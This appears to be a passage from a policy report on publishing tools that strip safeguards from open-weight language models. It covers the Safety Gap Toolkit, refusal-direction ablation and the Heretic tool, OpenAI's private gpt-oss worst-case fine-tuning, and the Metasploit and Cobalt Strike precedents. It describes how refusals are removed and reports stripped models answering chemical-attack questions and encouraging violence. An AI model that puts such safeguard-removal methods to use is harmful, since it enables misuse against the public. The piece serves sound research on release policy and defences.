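| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
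| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

In these figures, the danger after the attack grows with model size, apart from a tiny difference between the two 70B models. The paper's main claim is that the safety gap also widens with size, but here it doesn't widen steadily, because the original 70B models already complied with 18% and 39% of the dangerous biology requests. A model with weak safeguards has a small safety gap because there is little to remove, so a developer shouldn't treat a small gap as good news without also looking at *E*.

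Refusal ablation was even more effective, raising compliance to 98% in the 8B model and to 99% or 100% in the 70B models, higher than the 95% given in the paper's summary. It also reduced answer quality less. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the 8B model's quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.92 after refusal ablation, compared with 0.70 after harmful fine-tuning. The measure *E* doesn't include this loss of quality, so a clumsy stripped model and a fluent one score as equally dangerous if their accuracy and compliance match.

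The product is also better for comparing one model before and after an attack than for ranking models by the danger they pose. After refusal ablation, the 8B model's *E* is 0.74 × 0.98, or about 0.73, which is higher than the fine-tuned 405B model's 0.68. Yet the 8B model is unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than a model fifty times its size. One reason for this ranking is that the team never produced a good refusal-ablated version of the 405B model. Another is that the two models' exam scores differ by only about a dozen percentage points. Also, since guessing gives 25% on the exam, a model that knew nothing but answered every request would still have an *E* of 0.25.

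### What each team released

Li and colleagues published mild questions with their answers in WMDP, while Dombrowski and colleagues published dangerous questions without answers in the Safety Gap Toolkit.

| Artifact | WMDP | Safety Gap Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 3,668 public, 122 private | 1,111 public |
| Answers | Public, after screening | Withheld |
| Training data | Biology forget set by request | 51 harmful examples for training and 20 for evaluation, plus harmless sets |
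| Code | An unlearning method | Two attacks, a settings search and the scoring |
| Altered weights | Models with suppressed knowledge | No release announced |

The paper also prints some of the settings that the team used for each altered Llama and Qwen model.

It isn't clear whether the harmful training set is gated. Dombrowski and colleagues describe it as part of the toolkit "out-of-the-box" and mention no application process or user checks, but they don't rule them out. The few samples printed in the paper contain little dangerous information and matter because of their effect on a model.

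Restricting access to the 51 harmful examples probably wouldn't slow many attackers, because two other methods work about as well or better. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained the models on 1,000 examples with only safe replies, many of them outright refusals, to imitate a developer who removes safeguards by accident. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86% in the 8B model, more than with the harmful set, and to 77% in the 405B model, compared with 80% with the harmful set. The other method, refusal ablation, needs no example replies.

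The impact statement is two sentences long. The first gives the goal of raising awareness of the safety gap. In the second, the team hopes the work "spurs more rigorous evaluations of LLMs" and encourages safeguards that resist tampering. The statement contains nothing about misuse of the toolkit.

FAR.AI gave a fuller case for release in its announcement. The toolkit gives developers a quick way to see how fragile their safeguards are, and puts the attacks and scoring in one place. FAR.AI also credits AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, with spurring stronger defences, and hoped the toolkit would do the same for open-weight models. This is a reasonable argument for publishing attack code. But the announcement also lists creating "helpful-only" versions of models, which don't refuse requests, as a use of the code, and it doesn't discuss who else might want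 them.

### Whether withholding the answers limits harm

Dombrowski and colleagues withheld the answers to the 1,111 questions to avoid "information hazards", or risks from spreading true information. But anyone with suitable hardware can download the questions, use the published code to remove a model's refusals, and have the model fill in the missing answers. The refusal-ablated 70B models complied with at least 99% of the biology questions.

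Those answers might be wrong, even if they score high on StrongREJECT. Answers verified by experts would be much more dangerous than model replies because a novice could rely on them, so withholding them would matter even if every model complied. But the paper doesn't describe experts writing or checking any answers to these questions, so the team probably either held back model replies of unknown quality or had no answer key to release.

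Leaving the answers out was still the right decision, if only because the grader needs no answer key, so other researchers can still repeat the measurement. Omitting the answers also keeps ready-made replies away from people who can't or won't run a model, but this benefit is small and shouldn't count for much in an argument that the release as a whole is safe.

Holding back content reduces risk more for WMDP than for the Safety Gap Toolkit, because WMDP's main hazard is its content. The WMDP release contains nothing designed to break a safeguard, so a reader who lacks the 122 private questions can't use the rest of the release to reconstruct them. The toolkit's hazard comes from combining its code with a capable model, and the code, like TamperBench's, will run on later models. A more knowledgeable model with its safeguards removed will give better answers to the same 1,111 questions, and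 FAR.AI can't control that by editing a data set.

The one limit on which models the toolkit could strip was technical. On the team's eight data-centre processors, the code could alter models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters, which left out the 405B Llama. The team stripped that model anyway, using separate code and a compressed copy of the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues list the size limit among the toolkit's shortcomings, suggest that support for compressed models could raise the limit past a trillion parameters, and invite other researchers to help.

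## The refusal-direction paper and the Heretic tool

Refusal ablation, the more effective of the two attacks in the Safety Gap Toolkit, came from basic research into how models refuse. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, along with their code and a short argument for why publication was acceptable. Within two years, hobbyists had used an automatic tool based on the same idea to make thousands of models with refusals removed. Few release decisions in this field have such a long public record for checking the researchers' reasoning.

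### One direction for refusal

The team studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the activations associated with refusal. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length one, and *h* is the model's activation at some point, then *r* · *h* measures how far *h* points towards refusal. This value tends to be high when the model reads a dangerous request and low when it reads a harmless one.

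Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal or only accompanies it. When they erased it, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one model declined to answer a question about the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

The team also showed that a one-off edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as steering the model by erasing the direction each time it runs. This matters for release decisions because whoever makes the edit can upload the edited weights as a file.

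The edit did little damage. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad exam, before the edit and 79.8% after it. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This is perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

The edit didn't always work. In another test, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests when it had its default system prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. The prompt offers little protection on an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can delete it.

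Arditi and colleagues called their result "an existence proof" and said they weren't sure whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as danger. Later research shows that a single direction is a simplification, though it is accurate enough to use in an attack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and reports a different direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

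### The ethics statement

Arditi and colleagues justified publication in two paragraphs at the end of the paper, arguing in effect that it added little risk. People already knew how to remove safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning. The new method was simpler because it needed no further training or set of harmful replies, and it could remove the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $5 of computing. The team accepted that this "marginally lowers the bar" but believed it "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models". They added that the risk from existing models was probably low but could soon become significant, and that policymakers needed to know how weak the safeguards were.

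This is right for an attacker who could already fine-tune a model, who saved some money and the trouble of collecting examples. But the argument only compares two methods for the same attacker. A method that needs no training run or harmful data set is also much easier to automate, and automation increases the number of people who can attack at all. Arditi and colleagues didn't discuss what others might build. They linked their code in a footnote on the first page but made no separate case for releasing it, apparently assuming that their defense of the method covered the code too.

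Their premise of low risk was also temporary, as they said themselves. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

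### From paper to push-button tool

Hobbyists began using the method almost immediately. On 13 June 2024, Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial with working code, and credited the researchers' blog post about their result. "Abliteration" is now the usual name for the method. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) traces several open-source implementations to the finding.

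Philipp Emanuel Weidmann later created the Heretic repository, on 21 September 2025 according to the code index Ecosyste.ms. In *Heretic*, the project's README, Weidmann, writing as p-e-w, cites Arditi and colleagues and presents automation as the tool's contribution. Users previously had to choose by hand how to alter each model. Heretic searches for a version that minimizes both refusals and changes to its answers to harmless requests. TamperBench similarly searches for the most harmful model that keeps 90% of its exam score.

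Weidmann compared the results on one of Google's Gemma 3 models, which originally refused 97 of 100 test requests. Heretic's version refused three, as did each of two versions that people had made by hand. Heretic's version had smaller side effects, measured by how far its predictions had drifted from the original model's. It scored 0.16, where zero means no change, and the others scored 0.45 and 1.04. Weidmann says anyone who can run a command-line program can use Heretic. These are the developer's own figures for a single model, and Weidmann warns that such measures don't replace human judgement. Even so, they suggest that a beginner with Heretic could match or beat a practised hobbyist without it.

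Financial Times journalists used Heretic to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). That is oddly fast, since Weidmann's README lists about 45 minutes for a much smaller Llama on a high-end gaming card.

### How far it spread

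By early 2026, p-e-w counted "well over 1,000" models that other people had made with Heretic and published. A later Heretic README gave the number as more than 3,000. In May 2026, Weidmann told the Financial Times that the number had passed 3,500 and that people had downloaded the models 13 million times. At about the same time, SourcePulse's *heretic by p-e-w* listed 21,748 GitHub stars (roughly, bookmarks) for the project.

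The model and download counts come from Weidmann, who benefits if they look large. Also, 13 million downloads doesn't mean 13 million people, because one person may download many versions and automated systems download models too. Even if the download count were ten times too high, the true figure would still be more than a million.

The total number of abliterated models, made with any tool, has also grown. An NPR report, published by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), gives over 6,000 on Hugging Face at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of labels. Casper's count from 2025 was already roughly 7,000 models without safeguards, so the totals depend on which models are included. Only NPR's two figures can be fairly compared over time.

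*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto start-up named Abliteration. At the end of August 2026, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Z.ai had released the original that same month.

### Weidmann's case and the critics'

Weidmann calls safety training "censorship". His main objection is that the large AI companies decide what is acceptable. He told NPR that having "this very small set of entities" decide creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that only the powerful will have unrestricted models, which he thinks would "lock in power structure forever". Heretic's website includes the call to "take control of the most important technology of our time". Its licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the software, provided they share their source code too.

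On misuse, Weidmann compares a model to a search engine. He says criminals' use of models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

Others share parts of this view. Labonne complained that heavy refusal training makes models less flexible, and NPR reports that users of commercial chatbots object when the chatbots refuse innocent requests. In the *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) from MCML, a German machine-learning centre, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss how mechanisms that keep models from spreading harmful content could also help censors. Stripped models also have professional uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and catching offenders, and another researcher suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist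 attacks.

The complaint about over-refusal is sound, but Heretic also removes justified refusals. Someone who wants a model to discuss a crime novel gets one that will also discuss real poisons. The shared trade-off in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that this kind of method would struggle to remove only the silly refusals. The argument about power is harder to answer. If only companies and governments can use a model without restrictions, that concentrates power, and better refusal training would not fix it.

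Critics mostly object to how many people can now do this. Alice (2026) describes refusal as a "concentrated, removable signal" rather than a deep property of the model. Alice sells protection against such problems, but its description agrees with the research. Schwartz says stripping a model used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can run a stripped model. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that the work once took "a more informed and persistent actor".

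In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, altered models answered questions about chemical attacks and wrote code to steal card details. The newspaper didn't report whether the answers were correct or the code worked, so the tests are good evidence that the models had stopped refusing such requests, but weaker evidence that they were dangerous.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research consortium, raised a different worry with NPR. He found that some abliterated models responded with cheerful encouragement when a user proposed violence, and he feared the effect on someone isolated. If he is right, "answering machine" understates what these models do, because they can also encourage a user's plan, which a search engine doesn't do.

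*Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, a security commentary, concludes that organisations should assume that built-in refusal can change and put their controls in the surrounding system. This is sensible advice for a company protecting its own service, but it doesn't help against a person running a model at home with its refusals removed.

### Did the released code matter?

Heretic would probably exist even if Arditi and colleagues had not released their code. Weidmann says he wrote it from scratch. In the README for the first release, he lists six earlier public implementations and says he reused code from none of them. Arditi and colleagues' repository is not on that list, but their paper gives the method in a few equations that a competent programmer could work from. Withholding the code might have delayed hobbyists by a few weeks.

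The code may still have had some influence. Weidmann credits Labonne as well as the paper, and Labonne's tutorial came with a program that readers could run and examine. People also still use the original code. An experimenter adapted it to a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters for *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The experimenter valued the code because it rejects edits that would damage the model's other abilities, a check that one popular hobbyist script lacks. So the research code did contain some know-how that others failed to reproduce.

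Withholding the whole paper might have gained more time, though perhaps not much. Other teams were already steering models with directions in their activations, and at least one had used the technique to get past refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite this work.

The timing suggests that convenience was the bigger cause. The method and code were public from mid-2024, and at least six other implementations followed, yet Hugging Face had only about 600 abliterated models that year. Heretic appeared 15 months after the paper, and by the following May its users had made thousands more. Better open-weight models and growing interest surely account for part of the rise, and we can't know what would have happened without Heretic. But the sequence fits the view that making the method easy to use added more risk than releasing the original code did. "The attack is already published" is therefore a weak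 defence for a benchmark maintainer who releases an automatic, well-documented version of it. A maintainer releasing one today could instead argue that Heretic already exists.

### What defenders gained

The finding also gave defenders something specific to protect. ReFAT, the TamperBench defence that trains a model while simulating the loss of refusal, depends on knowing what an attacker would remove. It did not withstand TamperBench's full set of attacks, since protecting one direction does not necessarily stop someone from retraining the model.

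A newer defence, Decoy Direction Optimization, has better results against the attack it targets. Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith of Carnegie Mellon University introduced it in September 2026, and Voss (2026) reports on it in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*. Muhamed also co-wrote TamperTest. A developer applies the defence by editing the weights of a finished model. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of standard refusal ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and it kept the rate below 10% across six model families. It cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

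The gap between 1.8% and 18% is a good argument for public attack tools. If the team had tested only the standard attack, the defence would have looked nearly complete. Testing with Heretic, a stronger attack tool that they didn't design, exposed more of the defence's weakness.

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study another attack, in which someone adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request. In one small model, the string suppressed the refusal direction, so the model processed a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. They tested only one string on that one model, but defenders need this kind of explanation and can't get it from a list of successful jailbreaks.

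These benefits arrived more slowly than the attack spread. The Carnegie Mellon defence came more than two years after the paper, and it can protect only models whose developers apply it before release.

### What hosting sites allow

When Heretic finishes, it offers to upload the altered model to Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's rules largely determine how easily other people can find the model. Stokel-Walker reports that the site's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Most abliterated models fall outside this ban, because removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show that its maker designed it for attacks.

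Hugging Face has applied the rule unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other people's models also remained, including one whose makers advertised it for offensive hacking and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

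A rule based on a model's purpose is hard to enforce when the main evidence of that purpose is the model's label, which an uploader can change without changing the weights. A ban on all abliterated models would be easier to apply, but it would also remove the ones researchers use. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argued for stricter hosting. He said that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering modified models to everyone. His point applies most to people who would never modify a model themselves but would download one that is already modified. GitHub, which hosts the Heretic code, is generally permissive about dual-use software.

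Removing abliterated models from one site would not end their distribution. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if platforms start taking such models down, and a company such as Abliteration can serve its models from its own computers.

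## OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: publishing results without the attack

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained harmful versions of the larger model to estimate the worst an outsider could do with it. OpenAI published the scores of these versions but withheld their weights. A small research team had made a similar choice two years earlier.

### The Llama 2-Chat study

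Meta had invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model it released in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid that training on a single processor for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). In a forum post with nearly the same title, they reported that the original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused three. The altered model did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability.

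The team decided not to share their altered model's weights outside the research group, because someone might misuse the model. They also withheld the training data and the exact method, because someone might copy the work. They published the general technique, the cost, the results and a selection of the model's harmful answers. They thought this was enough to convince people, but admitted that it might still inspire imitators.

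Publishing the results without the attack was enough for the paper's policy aims. These were to persuade Meta to reconsider releasing the weights of powerful models, and to persuade developers to assess the risk of hostile fine-tuning before any release. A policymaker doesn't need to see the code to act on the finding that the safeguards can be defeated for $200. The finding is much less useful to someone developing a better safeguard, who has no attack to test it against.

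Withholding the method probably didn't delay attackers much. Other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that would help with almost anything, and another team, working in parallel, published a similar attack that needed only 100 harmful examples.

Readers of the post still argued about whether it should have been published. One had found the same weakness and kept quiet, believing that nobody should publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another said their team planned to take its results privately to politicians. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, argued that someone first had to show clearly that current safety training fails. Another comment in the thread, apparently also from the team, offered a reader access to the altered model for research. If the team did make that offer, its rule against sharing the weights was less strict than the post suggests.

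### How OpenAI built its worst case

Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss what Lermen's team had asked developers to do, with a far larger budget than Lermen's team had. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using the same system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

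OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then tried to make the model better at dangerous work, which most tampering tests don't do. It trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text.

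OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues didn't train a version for that, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area and doubted that a little more training would change this.

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach the framework's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also wanted to know whether it would be more dangerous than the models people could already download. They compared it with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

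### What the altered models could do

The biology training made a clear difference on written questions. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version did worse at troubleshooting laboratory work. No model matched the experts' score of 54% on a test of finding errors in published procedures. OpenAI also built a new test from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts a strong expert's score on this test at 36.4%, and every model scored lower.

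Wallace and colleagues found that the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, and lower on their other biology tests. In the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice test too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. It's best to call the multiple-choice result a tie.

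The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, which helped make WMDP, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The hacking training achieved very little. On professional-level challenges the altered model scored three points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

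OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, without significantly advancing the frontier. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was cautious. It gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but didn't do the same for the other models, so the tests probably overstate how far ahead gpt-oss was. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High has no such margin, because if a stronger attack was possible, the true worst case is worse than the one OpenAI measured. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have fallen short of the best possible one. Their training sets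 were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

Whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek's model, which it generally beat in biology. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and their scores were close enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. This is a fair way to measure added risk, but it means two other companies' releases made OpenAI's look safer. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that risk can build up this way.

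### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI released the original weights of both gpt-oss models but shared some artifacts of the worst-case study only with outside reviewers.

| Artifact | Public | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | In outline | An early draft and unpublished details |
| Training data | Sources named or briefly described | A detailed account of the data and tasks |
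| Scores | Published | Preliminary results, then the published ones |
| Model answers | No general release announced | Transcripts from an altered version of another model, o4-mini |
| Training code | No release announced | Not among the materials METR lists |
| Altered weights | Withheld | SecureBio tested an altered model |
| Exact thresholds for High | Withheld | Withheld from METR |

heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, a news report on the release, adds that OpenAI was making evaluation code, prompts and guidelines public. Neither the paper nor the model card mentions this. Even if heise is right, code for scoring a model is not code for altering one.

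In one short paragraph, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that describing the procedure could help an attacker, but say they shared only high-level details and thought the benefits of openness were worth that risk. They state that they are not releasing the altered weights and give no separate reason for withholding them.

The description is somewhat more detailed than that suggests. The paper names several public datasets used in the biology training, and its account of which approaches failed could save an attacker some trial runs. But most of the difficulty is in obtaining the training system, the private data and the money, none of which the paper provides.

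### The case for keeping the attack private

OpenAI needed only the result of the attack to decide whether to release gpt-oss. If the altered model had reached High, the company could have delayed the release, changed the model or kept it closed without giving anyone else a way to repeat the attack. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in July that more safety tests were necessary before release.

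This argument is stronger for OpenAI than for TamperBench, whose attacks cost little to run and had already been published. OpenAI built its biology model with an expensive training system and data that outsiders didn't have. Publishing the weights would have given the finished model to anyone with the hardware to run it.

Withholding the version with only its refusals removed, by contrast, probably prevented little harm, because so many "uncensored" models were already public. Still, OpenAI had no need to save attackers the work of making it themselves.

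### What outsiders couldn't check

Keeping the attack private also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test. Anyone can download gpt-oss and attack it, but by then the release is permanent, and few outsiders have the resources OpenAI assumed its attacker would have. If an academic team gets a weaker result, that is little evidence of whether OpenAI's attempt was strong enough. This is a practical concern because outside retesting has already overturned published claims about tamper resistance.

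OpenAI ran the test on a model it wanted to release. There is no sign that it held back, and it reported many ways its attack could have been stronger. But a developer in this position has a reason to stop looking for stronger attacks once the result is reassuring, while a rival researcher with the code would have a reason to keep going.

A private attack can't serve as a benchmark either, because other laboratories have to build their own versions, so their scores aren't comparable. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing these risks requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

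### Letting a few outsiders in

OpenAI tried to make up for some of this with outside review. It asked the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to examine its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) reports that it submitted 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the urgent ones, including adding training data closer to the test of laboratory errors and reporting how much of a model's failure came from refusals. An earlier version of the laboratory-error test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. These changes made the worst-case estimate more credible, and the reviewers didn't need a copy of the altered model to suggest them.

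The review was narrow, however. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't reveal them or the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore judge whether the scores came from a reasonable test, but not whether they fell below an appropriate threshold for High.

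METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from such agreements, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before a tester publishes. These terms protect hazardous material, but they also let OpenAI block unwelcome findings, and readers of the final report can't tell whether it has done so.

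OpenAI said it asked for a review rather than a repeat of the experiment because few organisations outside the major laboratories could run training on this scale. This is a real obstacle, though a developer could get round it by letting outsiders direct training on the developer's machines. SecureBio came closer to an independent test by testing the altered model by hand as well as on benchmarks. It was still testing the model that OpenAI's attack had produced, so it could find dangerous abilities that OpenAI had missed, but not those that a better attack would have brought out.

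Government institutes could do more, because they can keep secrets and don't depend on a developer for work. Britain's AI Security Institute kept its prompt attack secret in Che and colleagues' study. OpenAI says it works with that institute and its American counterpart, but names neither as a reviewer of the gpt-oss method.

### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI relied on the same result for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. It had made them by training gpt-oss further without any new biology or cybersecurity data, and decided that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. That is reasonable for models so closely based on gpt-oss, but any weakness in the private test also affects the risk estimate for a second release.

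Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, took a similar approach in July 2026 with Inkling, an open-weight model of 975 billion parameters. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested versions of the model whose refusals had been suppressed, looking for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The card gives no scores for those versions, so readers have less evidence than they did with gpt-oss.

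The company did involve more outsiders. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes early access for four organisations, including FAR.AI, which tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in weapons-related subjects and cybersecurity. FAR.AI publishes its own attack code in the Safety Gap Toolkit, so the same group can work openly on released models while testing unreleased ones in private.

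Thinking Machines Lab also proposes releasing models in stages, beginning with monitored access, training on the company's own computers, or access for vetted defenders. Training on the company's computers is the most promising of these for tampering research, because outsiders could try their own fine-tuning attacks while the developer still held the only copy of the weights and could stop the release if the results were bad.

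Tse and colleagues now consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release, and want auditors to have full access to a model's weights and internal states. METR's review of gpt-oss would not meet that standard. But full access would not determine how much effort an auditor has to make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour.

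## Metasploit and Cobalt Strike: open and licensed attack tools

Security professionals were arguing about published attack tools long before anyone removed a language model's safeguards. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers need exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Two of the testers' best-known tools are Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit's developers gave it away with its source code, while Cobalt Strike's makers sold licences to buyers they had checked, but criminals got hold of both tools.

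### An open collection of exploits

HD Moore started Metasploit alone and released it in 2003. It was controversial at first, according to Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit*. The framework keeps exploits in a common format, so a tester can pick one and run it instead of writing a new program for each flaw. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes how a small group of core developers joined in, then a much larger community, before a company took over the project.

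Rapid7, which sells security software, bought Metasploit in October 2009. In Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009), Moore said there were no plans to change the licence or the way outsiders contributed. Softpedia's *The framework will remain open source* identifies the licence as BSD, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Users don't have to apply for access or say what they want it for. Rapid7 focused on the quality of the software, hiring an exploit developer, an interface designer and a quality engineer.

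A year later, Moore told Help Net Security, in *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, that the number of users had grown five-fold, that exploit modules had almost doubled, and that Rapid7's backing had made companies much more willing to accept the software. Rapid7 (2014) said that Metasploit could not stay relevant without a steady supply of outside contributions. TamperBench also accepts attacks from outsiders.

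A working exploit can also convince people that a system is vulnerable, even if they don't understand how it works. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) points out that testers sometimes have to convince an operator of a vulnerability, and the operator may then have to convince managers that it is urgent. The same paper acknowledges that criminals also use Metasploit.

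Attackers need only download Metasploit. The hacking group Turla used it for the first stage of its break-ins for about two years, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer told The Daily Swig in *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). If an attempt failed, Turla could withdraw, leaving only traces of a tool that anyone might have used.

### A licensed tool and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012. Security teams use it to rehearse attacks and plan their response. It simulates an intruder who has already got into a network, using a remote server to control a program on the infected machine. Fortra, its current owner, bought it in 2020.

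Cobalt Strike's sellers tried to keep it away from criminals. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 post defending open tools, describes a highly restricted release in which the sellers checked buyers and refused to sell overseas. It also says that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies, which are altered to work without a valid licence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's NCA Leads Major Cobalt Strike Takedown* reports that criminals stole older versions and cracked them for distribution. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, adds that attackers sometimes crack trial versions or steal licences from others, including other attackers.

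By 2020 the licensed Cobalt Strike was at least as popular with attackers as the free Metasploit. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that of more than 10,000 control servers seen that year, 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit. A server count doesn't measure the number of attacks, and some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that checking buyers had kept Cobalt Strike scarce.

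In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's public health service. Microsoft reports that they took over more than 80% of the service's IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, criminals used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

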